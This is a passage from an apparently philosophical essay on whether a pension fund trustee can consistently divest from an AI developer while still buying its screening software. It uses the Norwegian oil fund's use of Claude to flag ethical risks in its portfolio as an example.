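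Liberman's condition about constrained choice gives a better reason to treat the cases differently. A fund can easily replace Anthropic, but it can't avoid half of a major index without a serious risk to its savers' pensions. Trustees who exclude one developer and keep another for this reason should admit that they are compromising, because it would be misleading to suggest that the company they kept is safer. The compromise is hardest to defend on grounds of taint, because a large company's wrongdoing taints its owners as much as a small one's. It is easier to defend on expressive grounds, since a fund that excludes what it reasonably can and explains why it goes no further doesn't show indifference to the danger.

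The fund may also be one of the company's customers. Norway's Oil Fund has used Claude since November 2024 to look for ethical problems in its portfolio, according to 張, in *挪威主權基金曝用AI篩ESG風險 多次成功識別搶先市場出售避損*. Within 24 hours of an investment, the software flags companies that may have links to forced labour, corruption or fraud. Staff check the results before they act, and they have often sold the shares before the rest of the market reacted.

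Suppose the trustee's fund excludes Anthropic from its investments but pays it $100,000 a year for the same service. Like payments for the dam company's electricity, this money goes straight to the company. If she objects to supplying Anthropic with money, she should have given up the service rather than the investment.

She could reply that the software helps her avoid companies that use forced labour, and that no human team could check thousands of companies so quickly. This might be a good enough reason to use it, especially if the only comparable models come from other frontier developers. But the strength of this reply depends on what she objects to. If she thinks that Anthropic is reckless and a rival is more careful, she can switch to the rival. If she has spent ten years arguing that nobody should build such systems, she will struggle to explain why her fund relies on one every day,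 and her commitment may require her to pay analysts to do the work more slowly.
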